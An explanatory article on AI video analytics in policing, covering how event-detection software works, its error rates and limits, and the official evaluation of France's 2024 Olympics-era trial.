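# AI video analytics in policing and public safety: situational awareness, automated alerts and proportionate monitoring

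## What police video analytics does and why agencies want it

Police video analytics is software that extracts objects, events or descriptions from live or recorded footage from public cameras. Police forces, city governments and transport operators run it over closed-circuit television (CCTV) networks, often installed years before the software. When the software detects something it is set to report, such as a person on a railway track, it alerts the control-room operator watching the screens. The operator looks at the picture and decides whether anyone needs to go there.

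The case for buying video analytics starts with the shortage of people to watch the cameras. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras (20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains) but only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation of France's trial of such software. Even if fifty operators were on duty at once, a generous assumption given night shifts and holidays, each would be responsible for 1,400 cameras. Most live footage must therefore go unwatched, and the cameras serve mainly to provide recordings after a crime or an accident.

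Smaller networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues reviewed the research on CCTV operators and found reports of up to 50 screens to watch at once, and of single operators responsible for up to 175 cameras. In laboratory studies, performance drops noticeably when people monitor just four scenes at once. In one later experiment, the amount of visual information mattered more than the number of feeds, so a single picture of a crowded square can also overload a viewer.

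Operators cope by guessing where trouble will be. They sensibly watch the car park camera more closely after a run of thefts, but observers in control rooms have also seen them single out young men in hooded sweatshirts. Some employers give them little more guidance than to "look out for incidents". Software that works from a written list of events is at least meant to apply the same rule to everyone in view, though it may not do so equally well for everyone.

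Agencies mostly justify video analytics as a way to make better use of their staff. Police in Belize want AI to analyse CCTV footage so that more officers can stay on the streets, according to Greater Belize Media's *Police Want AI Surveillance, But What About Your Privacy?* (2026). In ntv's *Senatorin* (2026), Iris Spranger, the Berlin senator responsible for the police, says the city's new system is meant to help deploy officers in a more targeted way. In the United States, the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) describes agencies with more data than they have time to use, "especially video", and reports that 93% of the country's nearly 18,000 state and local forces have fewer than 100 sworn officers. The hope in each case is to save time, but alerts will do that only if they are right often enough to be worth checking, and someone must still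 be free to respond for them to help the public.

### Situational awareness in a control room

Control room staff want what is usually called situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening in an area, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels (perception, comprehension and projection), each of which depends on the ones below it. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* calls this the most widely adopted framework for the subject.

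An operator watching a suitcase on a station platform illustrates the difference. Perceiving means noticing the case and that nobody is beside it. Understanding means working out whether the owner has left or is standing just out of view, perhaps by rewinding the footage to see who put the case down. Projecting means foreseeing that a full train will arrive in four minutes and that closing the platform now will push its passengers onto a narrow staircase.

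Software like that in the French trial works almost entirely at the level of perception. If the rule is "no person next to the object for one minute", it will flag both a forgotten suitcase and one whose owner has stepped out of frame. The evaluation committee accepted an alert as reasonable for either, since a human would then check. Some alerts also help with projection, such as a warning that a crowd has become too dense, which can arrive before anyone is hurt. But the operator still needs information the camera does not supply, such as when the concert next door will end.

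Hodgetts and colleagues point out that when operators switch to a different camera, their awareness falls until they have taken in the new scene. Every alert forces such a switch, often to a place the operator has not viewed that day.

### Live alerts, search and the joined picture

The software does three rather different jobs, and many products combine them.

Live alerts are meant to get someone to the scene while the event is still happening. The French trial permitted alerts for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people on the ground and fires. Alerts must arrive quickly to be useful, and a wrong one interrupts someone who is already busy.

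Search works on recorded footage. An investigator can ask for every appearance of a white van, or of a person in a red coat, and get a set of clips instead of watching days of video. Errors matter less at this stage because a wrong clip wastes only a few seconds, though drawing the wrong conclusion from a clip is a separate risk. Demand is high. Hodgetts and colleagues cite a Scotland Yard review of 90 murder cases over one year, which found that detectives had used CCTV footage in 86 and that it was key to solving 65. French law treats search separately from live analysis. Police may run analysis software on recordings in a criminal investigation under a judge's authority, but using it live to prevent disorder required the special trial law.

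The third job is to combine many feeds, often with other data such as emergency calls, into one picture of the city. In Kuala Lumpur, city hall and the police jointly operate some 10,000 cameras at major roads, public areas and commercial centres, all managed from a single command centre (The Rakyat Post, 2026). A minister, Hannah Yeoh, credits the system with better coordination between agencies. In the United States, police control rooms of this type are called real-time crime centres.

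A government can allow one of these functions without the others. France, for example, allowed live alerts in its trial but barred any automated link between the software and other personal data.

### Right alerts, wrong alerts and missed events

Any detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two. If it looks for abandoned bags, a true positive is an alert for an abandoned bag, and a false positive is an alert when there is no such bag. A false negative is an abandoned bag that triggers no alert, and a true negative is a scene without an abandoned bag that triggers no alert.

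Two ratios summarise the software's performance. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (true positives), and recall is the share of real events that trigger an alert. Both depend on the threshold above which the software raises an alert. The threshold can be a length of time (the bag has stood alone for a minute), a number of people per square metre, or a score between 0 and 1 for how closely an image resembles the bags in the training data.

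Take an invented station whose cameras produce 10,000 one-minute clips in a day, 20 of which show an abandoned bag. The same software could give these results at two settings:

| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 162 | 9,818 | 10% | 90% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 12 | 9,968 | 50% | 60% |

At the low threshold, the operator checks 180 alerts to find 18 bags. At the high threshold, the operator checks only 24 alerts, but the software misses eight bags. Which is better depends on how serious a missed bag would be and how many alerts staff can handle before they stop taking them seriously. Overall accuracy, which often appears in advertising, doesn't help with this choice. At the high threshold, the software classifies 99.8% of clips correctly, but so would a program that never sent an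 alert.

Filling in such a table for a real station is hard. To count the false negatives, people have to review the footage independently of the software, and the French evaluators complained that this seldom happened. Recall is therefore often unknown even where precision is well documented. Precision is also hard to measure, because people disagree about what counts as a false alert. If the software reports a maintenance worker in a closed zone, the detection is correct but useless to the operator. The committee called this an operational false positive, as opposed to a technical one, where the event did not happen. An agency that counts such alerts as successes will publish a much higher precision figure than one that does not, even if both use identical software.

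### Events, faces and number plates

Much of the public argument about these systems is about facial recognition, which is different from event detection. Event detection alerts an operator when, for example, someone is lying on a station platform. Facial recognition compares that person's face with stored images to identify them. Number-plate reading converts a plate into text, which police can check against a list of wanted vehicles or keep as a record of where a car has been.

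France's data protection authority, the CNIL, draws a legal distinction between "augmented" cameras and biometric systems based on whether the purpose is to identify people. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) defines augmented cameras as ones with software that analyses images automatically, for instance to detect shapes and objects or to analyse movements. The definition excludes biometric systems, which process a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics to identify or authenticate that individual uniquely. Augmented cameras can therefore examine faces, as long as the purpose is not to identify people. For example, CNIL (2024) lists mask-wearing among the things they can infer, which software can do by examining faces without identifying anyone.

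The distinction between biometric identification and other video analytics matters legally and politically. In France, biometric identification falls under a separate legal regime, and the Constitutional Council gave the absence of facial recognition as one of its reasons for upholding the trial law. "No facial recognition" is also the easiest reassurance for a politician to give, though its value is open to question.

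In some places, the distinction between facial recognition and other video analytics matters less than it sounds, because the same equipment can often do both. *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* (Wood, 2026) reports that Dallas police are buying AI cameras with crowd detection and built-in facial recognition, though a police representative said the department does not plan to use the latter. In such a case, the distinction depends on a setting and the department's promise. The French interior ministry had a similar arrangement with BriefCam, a program for analysing recorded video. Police services generally did not use its facial recognition function, but the CNIL learned of one investigation in which somebody had. Elsewhere, nobody makes such a promise. According to Stratsea's *Is Malaysia Building Surveillance Faster Than It Can Govern?* (2026),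 the Kuala Lumpur cameras combine facial recognition with behavioural analytics and geo-fencing (alerts tied to a boundary on the map). In Britain, Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* describes local councils adding facial recognition to their own networks.

Some software can follow people without identifying them. SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP took part in a €13.3 million European project to develop software that would find an abandoned bag, link it to its owner and then locate the owner. The project ruled out biometric data and relied on "similarity search", which picks a person out by features such as general shape and the colour of their clothes. This does not reveal the person's name, but it lets an operator follow them from camera to camera, which is a large part of what people fear from facial recognition. Number-plate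 readers raise the same worry. In *Cities have power over surveillance technology. They should use it*, Lawrence (2026) reports a former police chief's advice to American cities on how to stop these readers from being used to track and target residents.

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, objects to a system that analyses behaviour. She argues in an interview, Kurz's *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* (2026), that people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. If she is right, banning facial recognition would address only part of the objection.

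### From passive cameras to the systems of 2026

For decades CCTV only recorded video, and any monitoring was done by people. By 2011 British police chiefs estimated that the United Kingdom had 1.85 million cameras. Early analytics detected motion. A program compared each new frame with a stored picture of the empty scene, or with the previous frame, and treated whatever differed as an object. A filter then predicted where the object would go next, so that the software could follow it across a line that someone had drawn on the image. Such programs lost people in crowds and confused people wearing similar colours. During the 2010s, deep learning enabled software to tell a person from a trolley, using neural networks trained on large numbers of labelled images. A rule could then refer to "a person in this zone" rather than a moving patch. Multimodal models, which process text together with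 images or video, followed in the 2020s and let an operator type a question about a scene instead of choosing from a fixed menu. Newer systems still use some of the older methods. Operators in the French trial, for example, drew zones on the image by hand.

The newest prominent case in Europe is Kottbusser Tor, a busy and much-policed junction in Berlin. In late October 2026, software there began checking the behaviour of everyone in view of 30 cameras, around the clock (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). It works from stick figures of the people filmed (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte*). London tried live analysis in its Underground from October 2022 to September 2023. Dallas is extending its network as local resistance to surveillance grows. Malaysian use reaches well beyond the capital. In February 2026, police in Mukah, a town in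 Sarawak, put AI cameras on the Pan Borneo Highway (AI Atlas, *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*). Belize had only plans in November 2026.

It is harder to say how common such systems are overall. The National Policing Institute polled 217 law enforcement attendees at an American conference on police accreditation, and 38% said their agency used AI, while another 32% said it was testing or evaluating it. The question covered all kinds of AI, including help with e-mails and press releases, so the share of agencies that run software on live camera feeds is presumably much smaller.

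## How software detects events defined in advance

Software that looks for a fixed list of events processes every video stream in the same few steps. A detector finds people and objects in each picture, and a tracker matches them from one picture to the next. The software then compares their positions with a rule that staff have set for that camera, such as a zone, direction, number or time limit, and alerts the operator when the scene breaks it. Most vendors keep the details secret, which is partly why Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, built an open system that anyone can inspect.

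### Boxes and tracks

A video stream is a series of still pictures called frames. Cameras commonly record 25 or 30 frames a second, but the software can work with fewer. In *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring*, Warnasooriya, Hajian and colleagues (2026) ran their software on five live CCTV feeds in a Bangkok university building at about ten frames a second each.

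The detector is a neural network that processes each frame separately. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "suitcase" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold.

Many systems use a detector from the YOLO ("you only look once") family. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the smallest version of their latest model has an average precision of 40.9 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the largest has 57.5. Average precision combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and this form also penalises boxes that fit loosely around objects, so 57.5 does not mean that the detector misses four objects in ten. Scores depend heavily on object size, and one of the smaller models they tested scored 64 on large objects but only 30 on small ones.

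Detection can be easier in surveillance footage, since the camera stays still and the detector has few classes to tell apart. After extra training on pictures from the same buildings, the Bangkok detector found 97% of the people in 237 test images, and 91% of its boxes were correct. Its boxes were correct less often for the people the system was meant to find, those who were falling, fighting, or sitting or lying on the floor (86%), than for everyone else (95%).

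Detecting movement requires comparing boxes across frames, so the tracker gives each person or object a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. It predicts where each numbered box will appear next, then matches the predictions to the new boxes by overlap and often by appearance. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, also uses low-scoring boxes, which helps when someone is half hidden.

When two people cross and one briefly hides the other, the software may swap their numbers, an error researchers call an identity switch. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) presents a tracker that looks for such swaps after every overlap, and compares it with others on MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds. In the table, IDF1 is a score out of 100 for how well a tracker keeps the right number on each person.

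| Tracker | IDF1 | Identity switches | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Track | 80.9 | 719 | 0.6 |
| ByteTrack | 75.2 | 1,223 | 17.5 |
| UCMCTrack | 77.4 | 1,335 | 44.8 |

FC-Track needs more than a second and a half per frame on a powerful graphics card, so a live system monitoring a crowd would have to use a less accurate tracker. On an easier set of videos, ByteTrack's identity switches lasted 33 frames on average, or at least a second. These switches matter a lot if a rule depends on who put down a bag, but hardly at all if it only depends on whether somebody is on the track.

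### Four rules

Once the software has tracks, the rules for detecting events are short. In the version below, the density limit, the one-minute limit for an unattended bag and the 30-second gap between alerts come from the French trial. The other numbers are examples.

```
For every new frame:
    boxes  = what the detector finds, if the score is 0.5 or more
    tracks = boxes linked to those in earlier frames

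INTRUSION
    if a person's feet are inside the closed zone
    for 5 frames in a row: alert

WRONG WAY
    if a person or vehicle has moved more than 1 metre
    against the permitted direction in 2 seconds: alert

CROWD DENSITY
    if the zone holds more than 10 people
    and people / area of zone > 5 per square metre: alert

ABANDONED OBJECT
    if a bag has stayed within 0.3 metres of one spot for 60 seconds
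    and nobody has been within 2 metres of it for 60 seconds: alert

Before sending any alert:
    if the same rule fired in the same zone of the same camera
    in the last 30 seconds: do not send it again
```

The intrusion rule waits for five frames because a detector can make a mistake that lasts only a moment. Dumitru and Spînu tested the effect of waiting on fire and smoke detection. Their software gave a false alarm in 13 of 25 harmless videos when a single frame could trigger the alarm. Requiring the fire or smoke to persist over several frames and pass checks on size and colour cut this to one video, and the software still caught 23 of 24 real cases.

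Waiting five frames does not filter out a false detection caused by something that stays in view, such as an illuminated sign. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the two products that tried to detect fires in the French trial flagged car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset.

The alert contains little more than the camera, the time and the type of event. Neither French product marked the person or object that triggered the alert, so the operator had to search the picture for it. RATP wanted such a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture for themselves.

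### A suitcase whose owner is out of frame

The rule for abandoned objects has two common versions. The simpler one, shown in the pseudocode above, restarts the clock whenever anyone comes near the bag. *Abandoned Object Detection in Video-Surveillance*, a survey of the field, describes this as treating the nearest person as the owner. *A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage* describes a stricter version, used in a system designed for an airport. The clock starts once everyone who was initially near the bag has moved away, and later passers-by do not affect it.

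Suppose a woman with a suitcase stops at the edge of the camera's view. The tracker assigns her the number 17 and the suitcase 18. She then sits on a bench 1.5 metres from the suitcase, just out of view.

| Time | What happens | Clock if anyone counts | Clock if only the first people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Woman and suitcase stop | Not running | Not running |
| 10 s | She sits down out of frame, and track 17 ends | Starts | Starts |
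| 40 s | A man walks past the case | Back to zero | 30 s |
| 42 s | He is more than 2 metres away | Starts again | 32 s |
| 70 s | Nothing | 28 s | 60 s: alert |
| 102 s | Nothing | 60 s: alert | Already sent |

Both versions raise an alert, although the case has never been more than 1.5 metres from its owner. A longer time limit would only delay the false alert, because she could sit there for half an hour. A second camera facing the bench would prevent it if the software could combine the two views.

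A track number also lasts only as long as the track. If the woman comes back into view at 75 seconds, the tracker will probably give her a new number. The strict rule then treats her as a different person and keeps counting the case as abandoned while she stands beside it. To recognise her, the software would have to compare her appearance with that of the person it tracked as number 17, which the products in the French trial could not do. Even that might not be enough, because families and friends look after each other's luggage. ITEA's *AI-powered detection and tracking of passengers and their luggage*, which describes a system for trains, gives the example of a backpack that one person brings aboard and another takes away.

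The simple rule avoids that problem but can miss abandoned bags, because each person who comes within 2 metres of the bag restarts the clock. If people arrive at random, m seconds apart on average, the expected wait for a clear minute is m × (e^(60/m) − 1) seconds. That is about six minutes with one person every 20 seconds, 67 minutes with one every 10 seconds, and more than nine days with one every 5 seconds. The Comité d'évaluation found that the software mostly detected bags correctly when the area around them was completely empty, which is unusual in a station or outside a stadium.

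The detector adds its own errors. It can miss a bag's owner if they are sitting down, their clothes match the floor or wall, or the bag hides their legs. In the French trial, it also reported benches, signs, buckets, cleaning machines, shadows and puddles as abandoned objects. It sometimes reported people sitting or standing still as abandoned objects too, especially homeless people. At SNCF and RATP, most alerts for abandoned objects were false.

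Some older methods detect anything new that stays in place, without identifying it. *Robust Detection of Abandoned Object for Smart Video Surveillance in Illumination Changes* describes one that keeps two pictures of the background, one updated faster than the other. A bag just put down soon becomes part of the faster picture but not yet of the slower one, so subtracting one from the other leaves the bag. The same subtraction would leave a new puddle or a moved bench, which is why later systems add a trained detector.

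Transport operators have tried to get past these limits. In the European project that SNCF and RATP joined, operators' tests showed that existing products were not mature enough, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The operators wanted software that would catch nearly every unattended item without giving staff too many false alarms. With the rules above, catching more items usually means more false alarms.

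### Flat pictures and hidden bodies

Intrusion is simpler to define, as a person inside a zone, but the software must work out where the person is standing from a flat image. If a camera is 4 metres above a platform and a passenger 1.7 metres tall stands 10 metres away, the top of the passenger's head lines up in the image with ground 17.4 metres away.

The general formula is d × H ÷ (H − h), where d is the passenger's distance, H is the height of the camera and h is the height of the point. In the picture, the head covers a patch of ground 7.4 metres behind the feet. If the track runs there, the passenger's head and shoulders appear to be on it. The French evaluators saw false intrusion alerts of this kind.

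The usual remedy is to test only the bottom edge of the box, where the feet should be. This fails when a suitcase or another passenger hides the feet. If the lowest visible point is half a metre above the ground, the software will place the passenger 1.4 metres too far away, which can be enough to wrongly locate them on the track. Staff can also move the edge of the zone back from the platform, but the smaller zone may miss someone who is in danger because they are sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the side.

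In the French trial, the software also reported false intrusions because of moving branches, animals, insects and reflections. It did the same when passengers got on or off a train whose outline it had not separated from the track.

Wrong-way detection depends on the direction that staff enter for each zone and on how much movement triggers an alert. At an Olympic site, one step backwards was enough. During a marathon in Cannes, the permitted direction was reversed in the software, and the supplier did not manage to correct it before the race ended. The software may also be unable to tell which way a car was going if the video stream drops out while the car is turning round.

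Crowd density is the number of people in a zone divided by its area, so staff have to tell the software how many square metres the zone covers. The software can count people by drawing a box round each one, which works while they stand apart. In a tight crowd people hide one another, so the count is too low when it matters most. In a zone of 20 square metres with a limit of 5 people per square metre, the alert should come at 100 people. If the detector misses three people in ten, the alert will come only when about 143 are present, or about 7 per square metre. Staff could lower the limit to compensate, but the share of people hidden rises as the crowd gets denser, so no single correction works for every crowd. Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate how many people each patch of the picture contains, without drawing a box round each one.

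Density counts depend on where the camera is placed. The Paris police had trouble counting tightly packed people with cameras mounted high up, while cameras very close to a crowd did not show whole bodies. Identity switches do not affect density counts, because the software counts afresh in each frame, but they do distort a running total of how many different people have entered a place. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) was designed to measure this problem.

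Crowd surges are harder to define than crowd density. The software has to find a group that gathers or scatters quickly, and in the French trial it sometimes reported people who were merely walking the same way. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics. There was no known surge to compare against, so it is impossible to tell whether that setting was right.

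### Weapons

A visual weapon detector is an object detector trained on images of weapons such as guns and knives. It cannot find a weapon under a coat or in a bag, and even a visible weapon may be too small in the image to detect. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 20 metres of street, a 20-centimetre pistol takes up about 19 pixels. Detectors often work on a reduced copy of the frame. At a width of 640 pixels, which Jocher and colleagues use in their main tests, the pistol shrinks to about 6 pixels. They warn that under the previous training method, objects smaller than 8 pixels could contribute nothing to what the detector learned.

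Poor video quality, changing light and harmless objects of a similar shape make guns harder to detect, according to *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025). The paper's method first determines whether a clip contains a gun, and only then tries to locate it.

Dumitru and Spînu trained their detector to recognise a single class, "weapon", since an operator needs to know about a knife as much as a pistol. They also kept pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards in the training set as examples of what not to flag. On 2,191 test images, the detector found 90.2% of the weapons with a precision of 94.3%. The test images were stills, however, and four in five contained a weapon. A street camera may go months without filming a weapon, so even a tiny error rate on ordinary frames would make most of its alerts false.

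A person's posture can help software identify guns. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector that analysed only objects mistook a student's book for a gun, and adding information about the student's pose corrected the error. But people hold out their arms for many reasons. At the Cannes film festival, the city's software raised alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some pistols that police officers wore close to the body.

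Results improved later that year with lower cameras and better settings. The software then detected soldiers' guns and an imitation weapon from a fairground stall, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons and could not identify who was allowed to carry a gun. Wintics, which supplied the Paris police and transport operators, had decided not to offer weapon detection because it thought its software was not good enough. That seems prudent, because a false weapon alert can send armed officers to an unarmed person.

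### Calibration, light and weather

Before anyone relies on the alerts, staff or the supplier must calibrate the software for each camera. They draw the zones, choose which events to detect in each, set the limits, and adjust the settings after watching the results. They can lengthen the gap between alerts, at the risk of missing a second event, or switch a rule off at night if no patrol is available to respond. SNCF initially spent almost two weeks on calibration before events that lasted one to three days.

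Alert zones and calibration depend on the scene staying as it was during setup. A knock or maintenance can shift the camera, leaving the zone over the wrong piece of ground. Event organisers also change the scene when they put up barriers and tents. At the NRJ Music Awards in Cannes, poor coordination with the organisers left some alert zones in the wrong place. In Paris, the operators calibrated in fine weather and had to switch off some cameras for a time when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics.

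Mounting a camera higher makes it safer from vandals, gives a view over people's heads and reduces the perspective error described above. At 8 metres instead of 4, the passenger's head would appear only 2.7 metres behind the feet. But people also look smaller in the picture, and the Comité d'évaluation found fewer false alerts when cameras were closer. Corridors and other enclosed spaces gave better results than open ones, perhaps because cameras there are better positioned.

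Better detectors reduce the need for local adjustment but have not removed it. *MV2GF* (2026) presents a method for detecting pedestrians with several cameras at once, designed to handle camera layouts absent from its training data. It handled new layouts better than earlier methods, but performed worse than earlier methods trained on the same layout as the test. The French products could not overcome this limitation by learning on site, because the state had ruled out software that keeps training on the footage it analyses.

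Detectors can fail completely in the dark. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three detectors on drone pictures, with thresholds set using clear daylight images. Cutting the exposure by 4.5 stops, to about a twenty-third of the light, reduced recall to zero for all three. In 300 real night pictures, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Extra training on moderately dark images helped a little with artificially darkened pictures, but not with real night ones.

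A street camera has lamps nearby and usually a closer view, so its results should be less extreme. Still, the Paris police found their software much less effective at night, even with infrared, which an agency would miss if it tested only by day.

### On the camera or on a server

The software can run inside the camera or on a server that receives the video. The French trial used servers, so the software could work with ordinary cameras that were already in place. But a server depends on its connection to the camera. Some cameras sent video over 4G mobile networks, which could not always carry enough frames per second for the detector to work properly.

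A camera that does its own analysis can send just the alert and a short clip, but it has less computing power than a server. Jocher and colleagues report that their largest model takes 11.8 milliseconds per frame on a type of graphics card common in servers, which is enough for about eight streams at ten frames a second if the card does nothing else. On an ordinary processor without a graphics card, the same model takes more than half a second per frame. The smallest model manages about 26 frames a second on that processor, but its accuracy score is 40.9, compared with 57.5 for the largest. Many cameras now contain chips designed for this work that will be faster than an ordinary processor, but a city that wants to use the most accurate detector with its existing cameras will probably need servers and good connections to them.

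## The French trial of 2023 to 2025

Many of the errors described above come from one trial. Between April and December 2024, French police, two transport operators and the city of Cannes used event detection at 33 events in about 70 places, under a special law for the Paris Olympics. The law required an official evaluation, which the Comité d'évaluation delivered in January 2025. Its report gives the number of right and wrong alerts for most types of detection. For several types, it also gives the number of right alerts that were useful, which was usually very small.

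### What the law allowed

Cities such as Nice and Marseille had bought analytics software for "safe city" projects before it was clear whether they could legally use it. In July 2022 the CNIL concluded that they could not, at least for policing. In its view the software changed both the degree and the nature of street surveillance, so only a specific law could authorise it. The Conseil d'État, the government's adviser on bills and the highest administrative court, had been moving towards the same position. The security failures at the Champions League football final in May 2022 also gave the government a practical reason to act. An official review and a Senate inquiry both recommended introducing a legal framework before the Olympics for software that counts people and detects crowd movements.

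Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 created that framework, which was to last until 31 March 2025. It covered sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, along with their surroundings and the public transport serving them. The trial therefore extended beyond the Olympics, and much of it took place at concerts and football matches.

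A decree of August 2023 listed the eight events that the software could report:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a closed or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd surges
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The list came from a national analysis of risks to the Games, which ranked lone gunmen, suspect packages, intrusions and dense crowds among the most serious.

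The law banned biometric identification, including facial recognition. It allowed only live analysis, so police could not use the software to search recorded footage for an offender. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person. The prefect, the state's representative in each département, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023) upheld the article because of limits like these. People in view of the cameras had no right to object to the analysis.

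The interior ministry narrowed the trial further in its tender. It left out drones, which the law allowed, because it thought the software for them was immature, and it ruled out products that keep learning while in use. The committee thought these conditions might have put off suppliers with more sophisticated products. Newer tools were already starting to use multimodal models, and the results below may not apply to them.

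The law allowed live analysis in one narrow case, which made it harder to defend anywhere else. SNCF and RATP cancelled the 2024 field tests they had planned for the European luggage-tracking project. According to a Conseil d'État ruling, the CNIL would not accept software for detecting intrusions at school entrances under existing law. But the evaluation committee heard that some local authorities were still using unlawful systems, and the département of Loire-Atlantique went to court to defend one on the Saint-Nazaire bridge.

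### Four users and two products

The state chose the suppliers for all users. A national laboratory tested five products on footage that the ministry had prepared, and price counted for 40% of the final score. To get some variety, the ministry decided that no company could be first choice in more than one region, but every user except Cannes was in the Paris region. The Paris police prefecture, SNCF and RATP all used Wintics, Cannes used Videtics, and nobody used the third supplier. As a result, the evaluation mostly covers one product.

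The four users set it up differently. The police put up temporary cameras, often fewer than ten, at most of their sites and usually looked for one to three types of event. SNCF and RATP each used up to 300 existing station cameras at a time to look for intrusions, abandoned objects, dense crowds and crowd surges. SNCF's operators received alerts on their ordinary screens, where they could check the scene from neighbouring cameras. RATP's operators worked in a separate room and contacted the security control post if an alert seemed important. Cannes used 17 cameras and was the only user to try weapon detection.

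By early January 2025, the ministry had committed about €886,000 to the contract: €385,000 for RATP, €238,000 for SNCF, €222,000 for the Paris police and €41,000 for Cannes. Each user had to repay the ministry for its share.

The evaluation committee had an independent chair and two groups of members. One consisted of members of parliament, a mayor, and experts on data protection, technology and civil liberties. The other represented the users, including the police, SNCF and RATP. Both groups approved the findings on technical performance. Committee members visited control rooms and talked to operators, but the users supplied the counts of true and false alerts, each applying their own definitions.

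### How many alerts were right, and how many mattered

The table covers the alert counts that users split into true and false. "All alerts" includes the false ones. "Useful" means something different for each user, as explained below.

| Event | User and period | All alerts | True alerts | Precision | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% | 11 |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% | No count |
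| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% | 2 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 102 | 38% | 21 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% | No count |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% | 1 |
| Crowd density | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% | See below |
| Wrong way | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% | See below |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% | See below |
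| Crowd surge | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% | See below |

The gap is clearest in RATP's figures. During the Olympics, its software raised 2,085 alerts for these three events, of which 1,569 were true. Operators passed 14 to the security control post, or about one alert in 150. The Comité d'évaluation also compares these 14 cases with "1,569 alerts", but that total excludes the 516 false alerts, which operators also had to check. For the Paralympics, the Comité reports 472 alerts and 7 cases passed on, but the 472 may also exclude false alerts.

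Precision was therefore RATP's main problem only with abandoned objects. Four in five intrusion alerts were correct, yet fewer than one in a hundred led the operators to call the control post. RATP attributes this to the large number of security and event staff already in the stations. The software also cannot distinguish a trespasser from a maintenance worker, which is the operational false positive described earlier.

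The precision of SNCF's abandoned-object alerts depends heavily on which objects count as abandoned. Of the 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were false, including 94 in which the software misclassified station furniture as luggage and 35 caused by reflections, puddles or lighting. Of the 102 true alerts, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment. SNCF considered an object worth checking if its contents were hidden, as with a suitcase, or if it was dangerous in itself, as with a gas bottle. Only 21 alerts met that test. Precision was therefore 38% when all true alerts are included, but 8% when only objects worth checking are.

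SNCF's claim that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were true deserves caution. Given its results for abandoned objects and density, that rate would require at least 685 true intrusion alerts, but SNCF counted only 660 over six events that appear to include the Games.

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet used to the software. For the Paralympics they reported 431 detections, of which 45 were false. They considered 55 useful, about one in eight, because these led the control room to take some action. That is a far higher share than at RATP, though "some action" is a looser test than sending someone to deal with an incident. The counts for fires and surges are too small to draw conclusions from.

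The first test in Cannes, during the film festival in May 2024, nearly failed. The software raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or one every 30 seconds, day and night, with a single officer on each shift. This count does not separate true alarms from false ones. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them and never got to the other 11,555. None required anyone to go to the scene. Zone crossing and wrong-way detection did work, but the people the software found in closed zones were all festival security guards. SNCF received about three alerts per camera over the whole Olympics, compared with some 2,200 per camera in Cannes, and needed no extra staff to handle them.

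Fall detection performed worst. The police abandoned it during set-up because the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person. The committee rated fire detection almost as poorly.

### Incidents that staff would otherwise have missed

The most demanding test of the software is how often it led staff to deal with a risk they would otherwise have missed. The committee called this number "extremely low" relative to the technical and financial resources used. It credited the Paris police with one such intervention and SNCF with seven: three intrusions during the Olympics, an abandoned object during the Paralympics, and three cases in earlier tests. RATP's operators forwarded 62 cases, apparently over the whole trial, and a few led staff to respond to an intrusion or an abandoned object.

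Cannes had one case, at the Christmas market. The software flagged a weapon at the funfair, where municipal officers found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall.

Arrests and fines were even rarer. SNCF's security staff booked one person for entering a closed tunnel, and national police arrested another who had been on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. In both cases, an operator saw the person on screen after an alert and called for help. RATP and Cannes reported no arrests or fines.

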